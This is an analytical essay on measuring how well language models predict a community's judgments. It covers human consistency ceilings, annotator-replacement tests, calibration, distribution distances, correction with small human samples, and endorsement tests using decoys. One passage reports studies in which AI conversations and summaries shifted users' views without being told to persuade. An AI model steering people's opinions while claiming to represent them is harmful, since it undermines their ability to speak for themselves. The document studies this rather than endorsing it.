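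The same correlation can therefore indicate different levels of accuracy, depending on how many people's judgments were averaged. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.80 with the averages of ten people, the corrected correlation is 0.95, which is nearly perfect. If the averages come from 100 people, the corrected correlation is 0.82, and the model still has room to improve.

The error in a predicted approval share on a single question should instead be compared with how much two groups of real people would differ. Bang and colleagues call this the human floor, the error that a perfect simulator of the population would still make. If 60% of the forum approves, two random panels of 100 members will typically differ by five or six points. A model that misses a panel's approval share by five points has done about as well as a second panel would have.

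All of these calculations for averages treat differences between members as noise, including the objections of parents who will never change their minds. A model can reach the ceiling for averages without being able to predict who objects, because predicting how a member's judgment differs from the item's average is a separate task with its own ceiling.

### Replacing a human rater

Another approach avoids calculating a ceiling and compares the model directly with individual people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a model would be a better addition to a group of raters than another human. Their test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 cases:

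1. Set aside one rater and find, for each case, how many of the other raters agree with that person and how many agree with the model.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Check statistically whether the model wins, after subtracting a margin from the person's figure because human ratings cost more. The margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
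4. Repeat this for every rater, with an adjustment for running several tests at once. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The design handles human inconsistency well, since the model only has to match what real people achieve on the same cases. But Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal model for this test always gives the majority's answer. A model that predicts "approve" for every member of the forum would do extremely well on the question about summarizing chats but would never represent the 8,000 parents who said no.

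*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version with the same property, designed for cases where different people rate different items, as often happens with crowdworkers. For each item, the test draws three human ratings, replaces one at random with the model's rating, and checks whether agreement in the group falls. Agreement is scored so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, allowing for statistical uncertainty. If human agreement is 0.5, for example, it may fall to 0.45.

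The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. The test's results were also sensible on an image-recognition dataset where the right answers were known. Eight of the nine model setups that were at least as accurate as a typical human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

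Opinions, however, have no right answers to check against. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group that held different views, a model that followed only the larger group usually passed the test. Omar and colleagues therefore offer two variants for cases where disagreement matters. One runs the test separately within each group, and the other also fails a model that makes the group seem to agree more than it does.

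They also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Any comparison with human consistency has this weakness, because when people's answers are mostly noise, a model can do as well as a person without having learned anything about what the community thinks.

### How reliable is the ceiling?

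The ceiling is an estimate, often based on very little data. Suppose that 18 of the 100 panel members contradict themselves on the chat-summary question. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 26%. Even if everyone is equally prone to slips, the limit for a perfect predictor then lies between about 85% and 94%. A model that scored 85% could therefore be at the limit or about nine points below it.

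*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much the choice of method adds to this uncertainty. The study compared several ways of estimating how much of a classifier's error is unavoidable because people disagree about the labels, using online comments labeled with emotions by three or four people each. The estimates ranged from 38% to 103%. According to the lowest, the classifier had a lot of room to improve, and according to the highest, its error was already below the supposed minimum.

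The trouble comes from having so few raters. If 70% of people would call a comment angry, three raters will agree unanimously 37% of the time, so a disputed comment often looks like a clear one. Methods differ in how much they allow for this, and some don't allow for it at all. After accounting for all the sources of uncertainty, Inoshita claimed only that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable. Inoshita also recommends using different raters to estimate the ceiling and to score the model. Otherwise the ceiling fits chance features of the same ratings, and a model can appear to beat humans when it hasn't.

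The time between the two rounds also affects the result, because people sometimes change their minds and a retest counts this as inconsistency. Bang and colleagues therefore treat the human retest as a lower bound on how reliable people's answers are. If 5 of the forum's 18 points came from real changes of mind, the slip rate would be about 7% instead of 10%, and the limit for a perfect predictor would rise to about 93%. A shorter gap reduces this problem but makes people more likely to remember and repeat their earlier answers, so they look more consistent than they are.

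Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with the survey's panels, which asked people the same questions two years apart. Their participants were more consistent on 108 of 131 questions, as expected with a shorter gap. The right interval depends on what the prediction is for. If moderators will keep a rule for a year, they also need to predict how members' views will change over that year. People may also give a different moral judgment when asked again, so test designers have to decide which judgment the predictions should match.

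Finally, the ceiling depends on who takes part. In the study by Park and colleagues, the recruitment firm counted 1,458 people as finishing the first round, and 1,052 of them completed the second. If the people who came back were more careful than those who didn't, their consistency overstates that of the whole group.

Researchers can also raise the ceiling on purpose by discarding raters who contradict themselves. This makes sense if those people were clicking at random to finish a paid task, but an inconsistent rater may just find the question hard. In the version of the forum where 36% of members are undecided, a strict enough filter would remove all 7,200 of them. The remaining members would agree with themselves every time, but they would no longer represent the forum, because approval among them would be 66% instead of 60%.

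## The view that the whole spread of opinion must be matched

People who hold this view object to discarding the forum's undecided members, because those parents belong to the community as much as anyone. They see a community as a distribution of judgments, with some members in favor, some against and some in between. So they think a prediction about the community should match that distribution, starting with the share of members who approve.

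A majority verdict leaves out the size of the majority, which affects what the moderators should do. "The forum approves" is correct whether 51% or 95% of parents approve. At 95% the moderators could switch chat summaries on for everyone, while at 51% they might let each family choose.

### Calibrating probabilities and calibrating shares

A model can predict the probability that a given member approves, or the share of the whole community that approves. These two kinds of prediction need separate calibration checks.

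Suppose the moderators withhold ten of their 50 cases at a time, rotating until the model has predicted every case without seeing its ratings. With 100 panel members, this gives 5,000 probabilities, one per member per case. The moderators then build a reliability table by sorting the probabilities into bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with the fraction of the corresponding ratings that were approvals.

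| Predicted probability of approval | Ratings | Average prediction | Actual approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 1,500 | 20% | 30% |
| 35% to 65% | 1,500 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 65% | 2,000 | 90% | 75% |

This imaginary model is overconfident. When it is 90% sure that a member approves, it is right only three times in four.

In the table for approval shares, each case counts once. The moderators average the model's probabilities over the panel to get a predicted share for each case, then sort the 50 cases by that share.

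| Predicted approval share | Cases | Average predicted share | Average panel share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 15 | 24% | 34% |
| 40% to 60% | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 60% | 20 | 87% | 72% |

The moderators need to sort the cases by the model's prediction, not by the panel's share. Cases at the top of a list sorted by panel share are there partly by luck, so even a perfect model would seem to underestimate them.

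A model can pass the check on probabilities but fail the check on shares. Suppose it gives each of 100 members a 70% chance of approving case A, and 60 approve. On case B, it gives 50 members a 70% chance, and 45 of them approve. It gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 5 of them approve. Across both cases, 105 of the 150 ratings predicted at 70% are approvals, as are 5 of the 50 predicted at 10%, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Yet the model predicts approval shares of 70% and 40%, when the real shares are 60% and 50%. A model can also get only the share right, as did the earlier one that assigned "approve" at random to 60% of members.

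A model can also be calibrated without any insight into individual members or cases. One that predicts the panel's overall approval rate of 54% for every member and every case passes both checks. Detecting this requires a score that rewards telling members and cases apart.

### Scoring a probability and measuring a spread

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with an approval counted as 1 and a rejection as 0. Lower is better. Giving every parent a 60% chance of approving chat summaries scores

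0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

Now suppose a model can pick out 10,000 parents of whom 8,000 approve, and gives them 80%. It gives 40% to the other 10,000, of whom 4,000 approve. Its score is 0.20. The Brier skill score compares this with a baseline, here the 60% prediction for everyone:

skill = 1 − 0.20/0.24 = 0.17.

A skill of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means perfect predictions. Predicting with certainty that every parent approves scores 0.40, which is a skill of −0.67. If each parent answers by mistake one time in ten, even the best possible predictor scores 0.09, so the highest possible skill on this question is about 0.63.

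When a question has more than two answers, the comparison is between whole distributions. Total variation distance is the share of people who would have to change their answer for the prediction to be right. It is half the sum of the gaps between predicted and actual shares:

TVD = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|,

where pₖ is the actual share choosing option k and qₖ is the predicted share. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, also counts how many steps along the scale each person would have to move. Suppose the forum could answer "no", "only if the teenager agrees" or "yes", scored 1 to 3.

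| | No | Only if the teenager agrees | Yes | Average score | Total variation distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' answers | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | | |
| Prediction A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.8 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Prediction B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.6 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Prediction C | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.0 | 40% | 0.4 |

A and B each misplace 20% of the members, but B places them two steps away, at "no" instead of "yes". C has exactly the right average but is the worst of the three on total variation, because it predicts moderate opinions for a divided forum.

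Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Beyond Averages*, where ten models imitated Korean shoppers choosing instant noodles. The human data came from an unpublished 2010 experiment, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. The baseline was the pooled human distribution, which ignores the promotion on offer. For the number of packs people would buy, the baseline's earth mover's distance was 0.64 and the best model's was 1.47 (lower is better), although several models came reasonably close to the average quantity. The models did much better at predicting brand choice, where the best one had less than a fifth of the baseline's error.

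### The panel is only a sample

All these scores use the panel's answers to stand for the community's. The forum's panel of 100 measures approval only to within about ten points, so even a prediction that matched the community's approval exactly would miss the panel's share by about 4 points on average.

Squared errors allow a simple correction. If p is the community's true approval share, q the prediction and n the size of the panel, then

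expected squared gap between prediction and panel = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The last term is sampling noise, which the moderators can estimate from the panel's shares and subtract. Suppose the average squared gap over 50 cases is 0.0064, a typical miss of 8 points, and the average noise term is 0.0021. The model's own squared error is then 0.0043, a typical miss of 6.6 points. The correction works on average over many cases, but for a single case it can produce a negative estimate.

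Without a correction for sampling noise, researchers can wrongly conclude that models are worse at predicting minorities' opinions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, had eight models predict how subgroups of Americans answered Pew Research Center surveys. Predictions looked worst for unusual groups, such as Republican atheists, but those groups had few respondents, so their measured opinions were noisy. The average total variation distance for Republican atheists was 0.277, of which 0.099 was expected noise. The remaining 0.178 was below the average error for typical groups.

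Researchers can also measure the noise directly by splitting the panel at random into two halves. The distance between the halves is a common version of the human floor. It is a lenient one, because each half has fewer people than the full panel and both are noisy. On the chat-summary question, two halves of 50 members would differ by about 8 points on average, twice the error of a perfect prediction against the full panel. Even so, the errors of all eight models in Rennard and Xypolopoulos's study were roughly two to four times this floor.

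The size of the panel also limits how close a match anyone can show. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, a 2026 paper on simulated experiments, puts the limit at 1.645 standard errors of the human figure, which is about 8 points for the forum's panel. Even if a model's prediction equaled the panel's share exactly, the moderators couldn't show that it is within 5 points of the community's view. They would need a panel of at least 260 members to do that.

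A fair objection is that the panel's answers are the wrong target even without sampling noise. If 60% of the panel approves but one answer in ten is a slip, 62.5% of the forum stably approves, and a model that matches the 60% is reproducing the slips too. Supporters of matching the whole spread can reply that a survey of all the parents would also find 60%. The better target depends on whether the moderators want to forecast a vote or know what parents firmly think.

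### SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of predicted distributions. It combines 20 existing datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. One part has 7,167 questions about broad populations, and another has 6,343 about specific groups, such as people of a certain age or religion. Models trained to follow instructions give a percentage for each answer.

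The score measures improvement over a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people).

Both distances are total variation distances. On the forum's yes-or-no question, a uniform guess is 10 points off. A model that predicted 57% would be 3 points off and score 70, and one that predicted 75% would be 15 points off and score −50. An evenly split question would make the denominator zero, so Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average distance over each dataset.

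The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Scores varied widely by dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.0 on people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the dataset closest to the forum's problem, but −38.2 on the Moral Machine dilemmas. Models were also worse at predicting specific groups than whole populations, especially groups defined by how religious they are.

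Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. Anyone who has seen a related survey can also easily beat a uniform guess. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave models a country's overall answers and asked how a particular group's answers would differ. On 400 group results from opinion surveys, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average total variation distance of 0.061, compared with 0.068 for a simple statistical model that applied each group's usual departure from the national figure. Imam founded a company that sells a competing model, which tied with Opus 5.5 on this test. The newer models are far more accurate than SimBench's scores suggest, but they started from the national answer, and no such figure exists for a community judging a new kind of AI behavior.

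### Why predicted opinion is too uniform

The most common failure is predicting too narrow a spread of opinion. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually strict test for this. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, using that person's answers to 258 questions. They registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have memorized the results.

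The simulated residents agreed with one another too much. The average variance of their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real residents. The distributions differed detectably on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of the simulated residents walked a few times a week, but only 16% of real ones did.

Bafna and colleagues still think the simulation is useful. It ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and a survey designer choosing among draft questions mainly needs that ranking. This is a reasonable defense of using the simulation for screening, but it couldn't reliably rank the questions by how much people disagreed. The correlation there was 0.31, compared with 0.92 between two random halves of the real respondents. Moderators who wanted to know which AI behaviors divide the forum would need the ranking by disagreement.

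Other studies find the same narrowing. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), models used fewer of the available answers than people did on 75% to 99% of questions, depending on the dataset. All nine models in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) left out some answers that real respondents gave.

Predictions vary less than people's answers partly because the task is to predict individuals. A model that knows little about each parent and gives its best guess will predict "approve" for all 20,000. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that the variance of language models' predictions was 67% to 85% of the human variance. The figure was 72% for a random forest, a statistical method that doesn't use a language model.

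Training adds to the problem. Language models first learn to predict text, which rewards them for giving some probability to everything people write. Developers then train them to give good answers, which rewards them for putting most of the probability on one answer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this second stage. The second stage raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them on the most divided questions.

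More capable models still misrepresent the spread of opinion. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested models on 15 social science studies and found that three frontier models distorted the distribution of answers more than a smaller open model did. In one of the studies, all three gave answers that did not vary within each experimental condition.

Asking a model for percentages instead of a single answer helps a lot. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), this cut the gap between predicted and human distributions from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, on a measure where 0 means identical. It can also make predicted opinions more spread out than real ones, as happened when Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked models to distribute 1,000 imaginary group members across the answers. A check of the spread therefore has to look for both too little and too much, and its result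 applies only to the way of asking that it tested.

Polling several models isn't a good substitute for polling people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine models with those of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The average total variation distance between the two sets of votes was 0.19 where people mostly agreed and 0.35 where they were most divided.

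Sampling noise in survey data can make a model seem to understate variation in opinion more than it does. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), about a fifth of the measured variance between societies was noise from the limited number of respondents. The study removed this noise before calculating how much the models understated the differences between societies.

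### Training on human answers

The most direct remedy is to train a model on the distributions of answers that people gave. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, using 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, with answers broken down by group. Their training heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to an answer that many people chose, even if those people were a minority.

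The models were tested on different surveys using earth mover's distance, where a lower score means a closer match. On one set of Pew questions, a uniform guess scored 0.178 and a fresh sample of real people scored 0.031. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, scored 0.138 before this training and 0.094 after it, which moved it from about 27% to 57% of the way from the uniform guess's score to the human sample's.

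*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* also found that a model trained on human data matched answer distributions better than the frontier models did, with an error of 0.076 compared with at least 0.125. Training on an earlier year's answers produced smaller gains in Baltimore. It raised the correlation for ranking questions by disagreement from 0.31 to about 0.44, but the simulated residents still disagreed too little.

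### Correcting a prediction with a small human sample

Moderators can also leave the model unchanged and correct its result. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines predictions for everyone with real answers from a few randomly chosen members.

If the model that separates the forum into two halves overestimates everyone by 10 points, it predicts 90% for the half in which 80% approve and 50% for the half in which 40% approve, an average of 70% across the forum. The moderators ask a random panel of 100 members, of whom 58 approve. The model's predictions for the panel average 68%, which is 10 points too high. Subtracting those 10 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%. This is better than the panel's own 58% because the panel happened to include more parents from the less favorable half, which is why the model's average prediction is lower for the panel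 than for the forum.

The general formula is

estimate = λ × (average prediction for all N members) + average over the n panel members of (real answer − λ × prediction).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model. The example uses 1, and 0 would give the panel's own result. The variance of the estimate is

λ² × Var(prediction)/N + Var(real answer − λ × prediction)/n.

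With predictions for 20,000 members, the first term is almost zero. The second is 0.20/100, compared with 0.24/100 for the panel alone, so the margin of error falls from 9.6 points to 8.8. Without the predictions, a panel would need 120 people instead of 100 to get the same margin.

A study needs fewer human ratings when a model predicts them more accurately. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many are needed when the model rates every item and people rate a random subset. If the model's ratings explain 70% of the variance in people's ratings, 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. If they explain 10%, even an unlimited number of model ratings reduces the number of human ratings needed by only a tenth.

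Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried this on three questions, about Americans' daily calorie intake, their standard of living and the Supreme Court. The models' uncorrected estimates of the average answer were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 human responses, with λ chosen to minimize the variance, reduced the average error to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

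Most of that improvement comes from the respondents, since a random sample of 100 gives a fairly good estimate on its own. The chosen λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied little on the model. The predictions made the human sample 1% to 7% more informative on average, and 14% in the best case. Setting λ to 1 made the estimates less precise than those from the human sample alone, because these models' predictions were poor.

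The 5% is also a relative error, which doesn't carry over to every kind of question. On an approval share of 60%, a 5% error would be 3 points, but a panel of 100 typically misses by 4 points, and weak predictions would barely reduce that.

Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human responses between training the model and correcting it. On the calorie question, the error was lowest with 20% for training and 80% for correction. The same responses can't serve both purposes, because a model looks more accurate than it is on answers it has already seen. The researchers recommend using most of the responses for correction in general, but the exact split may differ in other settings.

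Correcting the overall average doesn't correct the predictions for every group. Applying the overall correction to seven subgroups reduced the error for six but raised it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

A related method tests whether a rate is below a limit, for example whether members would reject fewer than 25% of an assistant's actions. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate how often the model flags actions that people reject and how often it flags actions that they accept. If these rates are 90% and 10% and the true rejection rate is 25%, the model would flag 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of actions. The assistant passes only if the model flags clearly fewer than 30% of a much larger set, allowing for uncertainty in the two estimated rates.

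### What the correction guarantees

A corrected estimate has a margin of error that is valid however bad the model is, but an uncorrected prediction does not. If the moderators simulate all 20,000 parents and 70% of the simulations approve, the usual formula gives a margin of about 0.6 points, although the true share is 10 points lower. Simulating more parents would shrink the margin without reducing the error.

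The guarantee comes from random sampling, so it fails if the panel consists of volunteers who differ from other members. It also covers only what the moderators sampled. The panel's answers about chat summaries show how wrong the model is on that topic, but the model's error may differ in size or direction for an assistant that reports a teenager's location.

In one of Imam's tests, an earlier version of his model improved on the national figure for opinion surveys, reducing the average distance from 0.078 to 0.068. But on a transit operator's survey, its adjustments increased the distance from 0.051 to 0.062.

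The moderators can widen the guarantee by sampling actions as well as people. If an assistant's log contains 2,000 actions, they can have the panel rate a random 100 and use those ratings to correct the model's ratings of all 2,000. The margin of error then applies to average approval across the log, but not to any single action the panel didn't rate or to a new kind of action absent from the log.

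## The view that stakeholders must endorse the verdicts

The moderators can learn from a corrected estimate that 60% of the parents approve of chat summaries, but not why the others object. Suppose two mothers, Anna and Ruth, both reject the summaries. Anna thinks a 15-year-old is entitled to private conversations. Ruth doesn't mind reading her son's chats, but she expects the AI to get them wrong. A model that predicts "reject" for both is right about both on the held-out test. If a more reliable summarizer appears next year, Ruth will probably change her mind and Anna won't. A model that had attributed Anna's reason to Ruth would then wrongly predict that Ruth still rejects the summaries.

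People who hold this view want members to see the verdict given in their name and the reasons for it. They also want members to confirm that the verdict represents their judgment, because only a member such as Ruth can say whether it captures her reasons as well as her answer.

Asking members to endorse a predicted verdict is useful when the verdict contains something they did not write, such as a reason or a whole statement of policy. When the verdict is only "approve" or "reject", it is better to have members rate the case themselves, because that is quicker and they are less likely to be swayed by the model's answer.

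### Asking a fresh sample about the abortion slate

Fish and colleagues ran a second survey with a new sample of 100 US residents to check the five statements on abortion that their generative social choice procedure had produced. Each person rated ten statements on the same scale from 0 to 6 and wrote which parts they agreed with, which they disagreed with and what was missing.

Five of the statements came from the procedure. Three were for legal abortion as a woman's own choice, one was for making it illegal in most cases, and one was for allowing it when the mother's life is in danger or after rape or incest. GPT-4o wrote the other five, a comparison slate, in a single step after reading all the original responses. The survey introduced all ten as summaries of earlier participants' responses, so people could not tell which slate a statement belonged to.

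The researchers then divided the 100 people into five blocs of 20 and matched each bloc to one of the procedure's statements. Of the 100, 54 had rated their assigned statement 6 ("exceptionally") and 30 had rated it 5 ("excellently"), so 84 felt represented at one of the two highest levels.

That figure depends on how the researchers matched people to statements. After seeing the ratings, they chose the assignment with the highest total rating. This makes sense for a slate, which only has to offer each person one statement that fits, but it means 84 is not the share of people who liked any particular statement. The average rating across all ten statements was 2.74, compared with 5.31 for the assigned ones.

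Choosing the best match also turns luck into apparent representation. Imagine 100 people who rate five statements at random and give a 5 or 6 one time in five. Each statement pleases only about 20 of them, but the chance that a person gives at least one high rating is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%,

and nearly all of these people would fit into blocs of 20. The real raters were clearly not answering at random, since the bloc matched to the anti-abortion statement was very critical of the three that supported legal abortion. Still, the example shows that the scale for this kind of score does not start at zero.

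The comparison slate, which came from a single request to GPT-4o, gives a better idea of what the procedure contributed. With the same kind of matching, 50 people rated their assigned statement "exceptionally" and 28 "excellently", while only three rated it below "well". The total of 78 in the top two ratings is six fewer than for the procedure, which has a mathematical guarantee, but in a sample of 100 that difference may be due to chance.

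The model also had no information about the people who took the survey, so their ratings didn't test any prediction about them. The ratings show that the slate suits Americans like them, but not that the model can predict which statement represents which person. To test that, the researchers could have collected each person's written opinion and had the model assign statements to people before collecting the ratings.

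### The earlier survey on chatbots

An earlier version of the paper reported a higher figure on a different topic. In November 2023, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, produced five statements from their answers and showed the statements to 100 other people. After each person was matched with a statement, 93 said that theirs captured their opinion "perfectly" (75) or "mostly" (18).

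The drop from 93 to 84 doesn't mean that the procedure got worse. Chatbot personalization divided people much less than abortion, and four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data. The later survey's scale also had more levels at the favorable end, to make people distinguish statements they broadly agreed with from statements that really matched their views.

The 2023 figure is less impressive next to another result from the same project. Before GPT-4 had seen any responses, it wrote six example statements for the original participants to rate. One said that chatbots should always let users opt out of personalization, and 49 of the 100 participants said it captured their opinion "perfectly". That is about two thirds as many "perfectly" ratings as the whole slate received, even though this statement was not matched to particular participants.

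The written explanations were more informative than the totals. Seven people felt relatively badly represented, and four of them did not trust chatbot companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe. Rules about consent and user control do little for someone who expects companies to ignore them. A held-out test would have recorded only these people's low ratings, but their explanations gave the researchers an objection that the slate had missed.

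### Why people endorse verdicts that are not theirs

People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Researchers measure this bias by asking some people whether a claim is true and others whether its opposite is true. Without the bias, both versions would show the same share of believers. In US surveys about political rumors, the share was higher when believing the rumor meant answering "true" rather than "false", by about 5 points on a carefully recruited panel and 12 to 15 points on a platform with more careless respondents. Asking community members to endorse a finished verdict invites the same bias, because they only have to say yes.

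The wording of the request matters too. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated their agreement with several statements about AI responses on political issues, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response includes my view". They tended to agree more strongly that the response was fair and that the AI had summarized the issue well. A father who objects to chat summaries could honestly agree that "the forum approves" is a fair account of the forum, even though he doesn't share that judgment. The moderators should therefore ask members whether the verdict and its reasons are their own.

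Ratings also reflect what people believe about the AI. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six language models. Each person first read a page that described their model either accurately, as more capable than it was, or as less capable. Before using the model, people who had read that it was more capable rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read that it was less capable. The gap narrowed over three tasks but didn't close, although the description made no difference to the quality of the work. The tasks included writing a message to apply for a sales job and inventing funny acronyms, so the effect could be larger or smaller when people judge a statement of their own views.

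There are signs of the same problem when an AI does speak for people. Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. But people who already liked AI were more satisfied, as were those with a stronger tendency to give answers that make them look good.

People may also approve of a stand-in because it is convenient. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), 60.7% of the paid online workers surveyed said that the recommendations of a "digital twin", a language model meant to answer surveys as they would, often matched their own choices. Another 31.5% said they sometimes did. But 70.5% named the automation of tasks as a key benefit, so many of them had a reason to think well of the tool. Their impression of how often the twin matched their choices is also weaker evidence than a count of the matches.

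Finally, a model's explanation can change the view it is supposed to describe. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals on topics such as taxes, voting and chatbots, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, but about 44% of the policy group said the conversation had changed their views, and that group's answers shifted more than the control group's. Reading a short text can have a similar effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI-written summary of a public issue reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than people who saw none.

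The new views may be better informed than the old ones. But if the model claimed to predict what Ruth already thought, her agreement after reading its argument is poor evidence that the prediction was right. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues changed their preferred budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average while an agent represented them. Some of that change is probably ordinary inconsistency, and nobody measured how much their answers would have changed without the process. Even so, people who were satisfied at the end were judging the outcome by somewhat different preferences from those they started with.

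### Choice blindness

People sometimes endorse the opposite of what they have just said. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues call this choice blindness. In their experiments, including taste tests of jam, people often failed to notice that they had been given the option they had turned down, and explained why they had chosen it.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended this to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). A slip of paper then came away from the page, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. An experimenter then asked each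 person to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed unanimously that 53% of the participants had defended the opposite of their original view at least once.

People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given an extreme rating, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversed ratings at the very ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than others did.

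The experiment was more deceptive than anything the forum's members would face. The participants had marked the ratings themselves, so they had good reason to trust the page, and the experimenter summed up each altered answer with a question like "so you do agree that...?" Ruth has less reason to trust a model's verdict, though she may trust it more if the moderators introduce it as "your view, based on what you told us". The participants also corrected nearly half of the reversals, so endorsement is some evidence of what a person thinks.

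Endorsing a verdict can also change what a person prefers. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people like an option more after experimenters make them think they chose it by secretly switching the options. A member who agrees to a wrong verdict may therefore come to hold the view it expresses.

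### Testing endorsement with decoys

The altered statements in the moral survey worked as decoys, verdicts that members should reject if their endorsement means anything. The moderators can build decoys into their own check:

1. Members rate the case and write down their main reason before they see any verdict.
2. Each member then reads a verdict with a reason. All the verdicts have the same format, and the moderators do not reveal who or what wrote them.
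3. Half the members, chosen at random, see the verdict that the model predicted for them. The others see a decoy, such as the opposite verdict or the one that the model predicted for another member.
4. Members say whether the verdict and the reason are their own, and what they would change.
5. Afterwards, the moderators explain the test and tell everyone which kind of verdict they saw.

Hiding the source removes the effect of the label, and the decoys show how much agreement any verdict would get. The ratings from step 1 let the moderators see which members endorsed a verdict that contradicted their own answer. The moderators should make this comparison themselves, since the moral survey shows that members may not notice the contradiction.

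Suppose 1,000 forum members take part. Half see the verdict the model predicted for them, and 84% endorse it. The other half see a decoy, which is the verdict predicted for another member chosen at random, and 62% endorse it. Only the 22-point difference is evidence that the model has captured something about individual members, because 62% would have endorsed a verdict predicted for someone else.

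The members' earlier ratings explain the 22 points. In this example, the model predicts 80% of the members' answers correctly, while a decoy matches a member's answer by chance 52% of the time.

| Verdict the member saw | Members | Endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Their own predicted verdict, matching their earlier rating | 400 | 380 (95%) |
| Their own predicted verdict, contradicting their earlier rating | 100 | 40 (40%) |
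| Another member's verdict, matching their earlier rating | 260 | 214 (82%) |
| Another member's verdict, contradicting their earlier rating | 240 | 96 (40%) |

Four in ten members endorsed a verdict that contradicted what they had said a few minutes earlier. Either they were being agreeable or the reason given for the verdict had persuaded them. In either case, their endorsement doesn't support the prediction.

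When the answer matched, 95% accepted the reason the model had written for them, compared with 82% who accepted a reason written for someone else. If the model's own reasons had also been accepted 82% of the time, total endorsement would have been 74% instead of 84%. So about 12 of the 22 points come from predicting the right answer more often, which a held-out test measures. The other 10 come from giving the right reason, which a test of answers alone would miss.

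The size of the gap depends heavily on the decoy. If the moderators had used the opposite of each member's predicted verdict as the decoy, it would have matched only 20% of the members' earlier answers. At the endorsement rates in the table, members would have accepted it about 48% of the time, and the gap would have been 36 points for the same model. The forum's most common answer, given with its most common reason, would be a much harder decoy. The comparison slate in the abortion survey was a hard test of this kind, and the gap there was six points.

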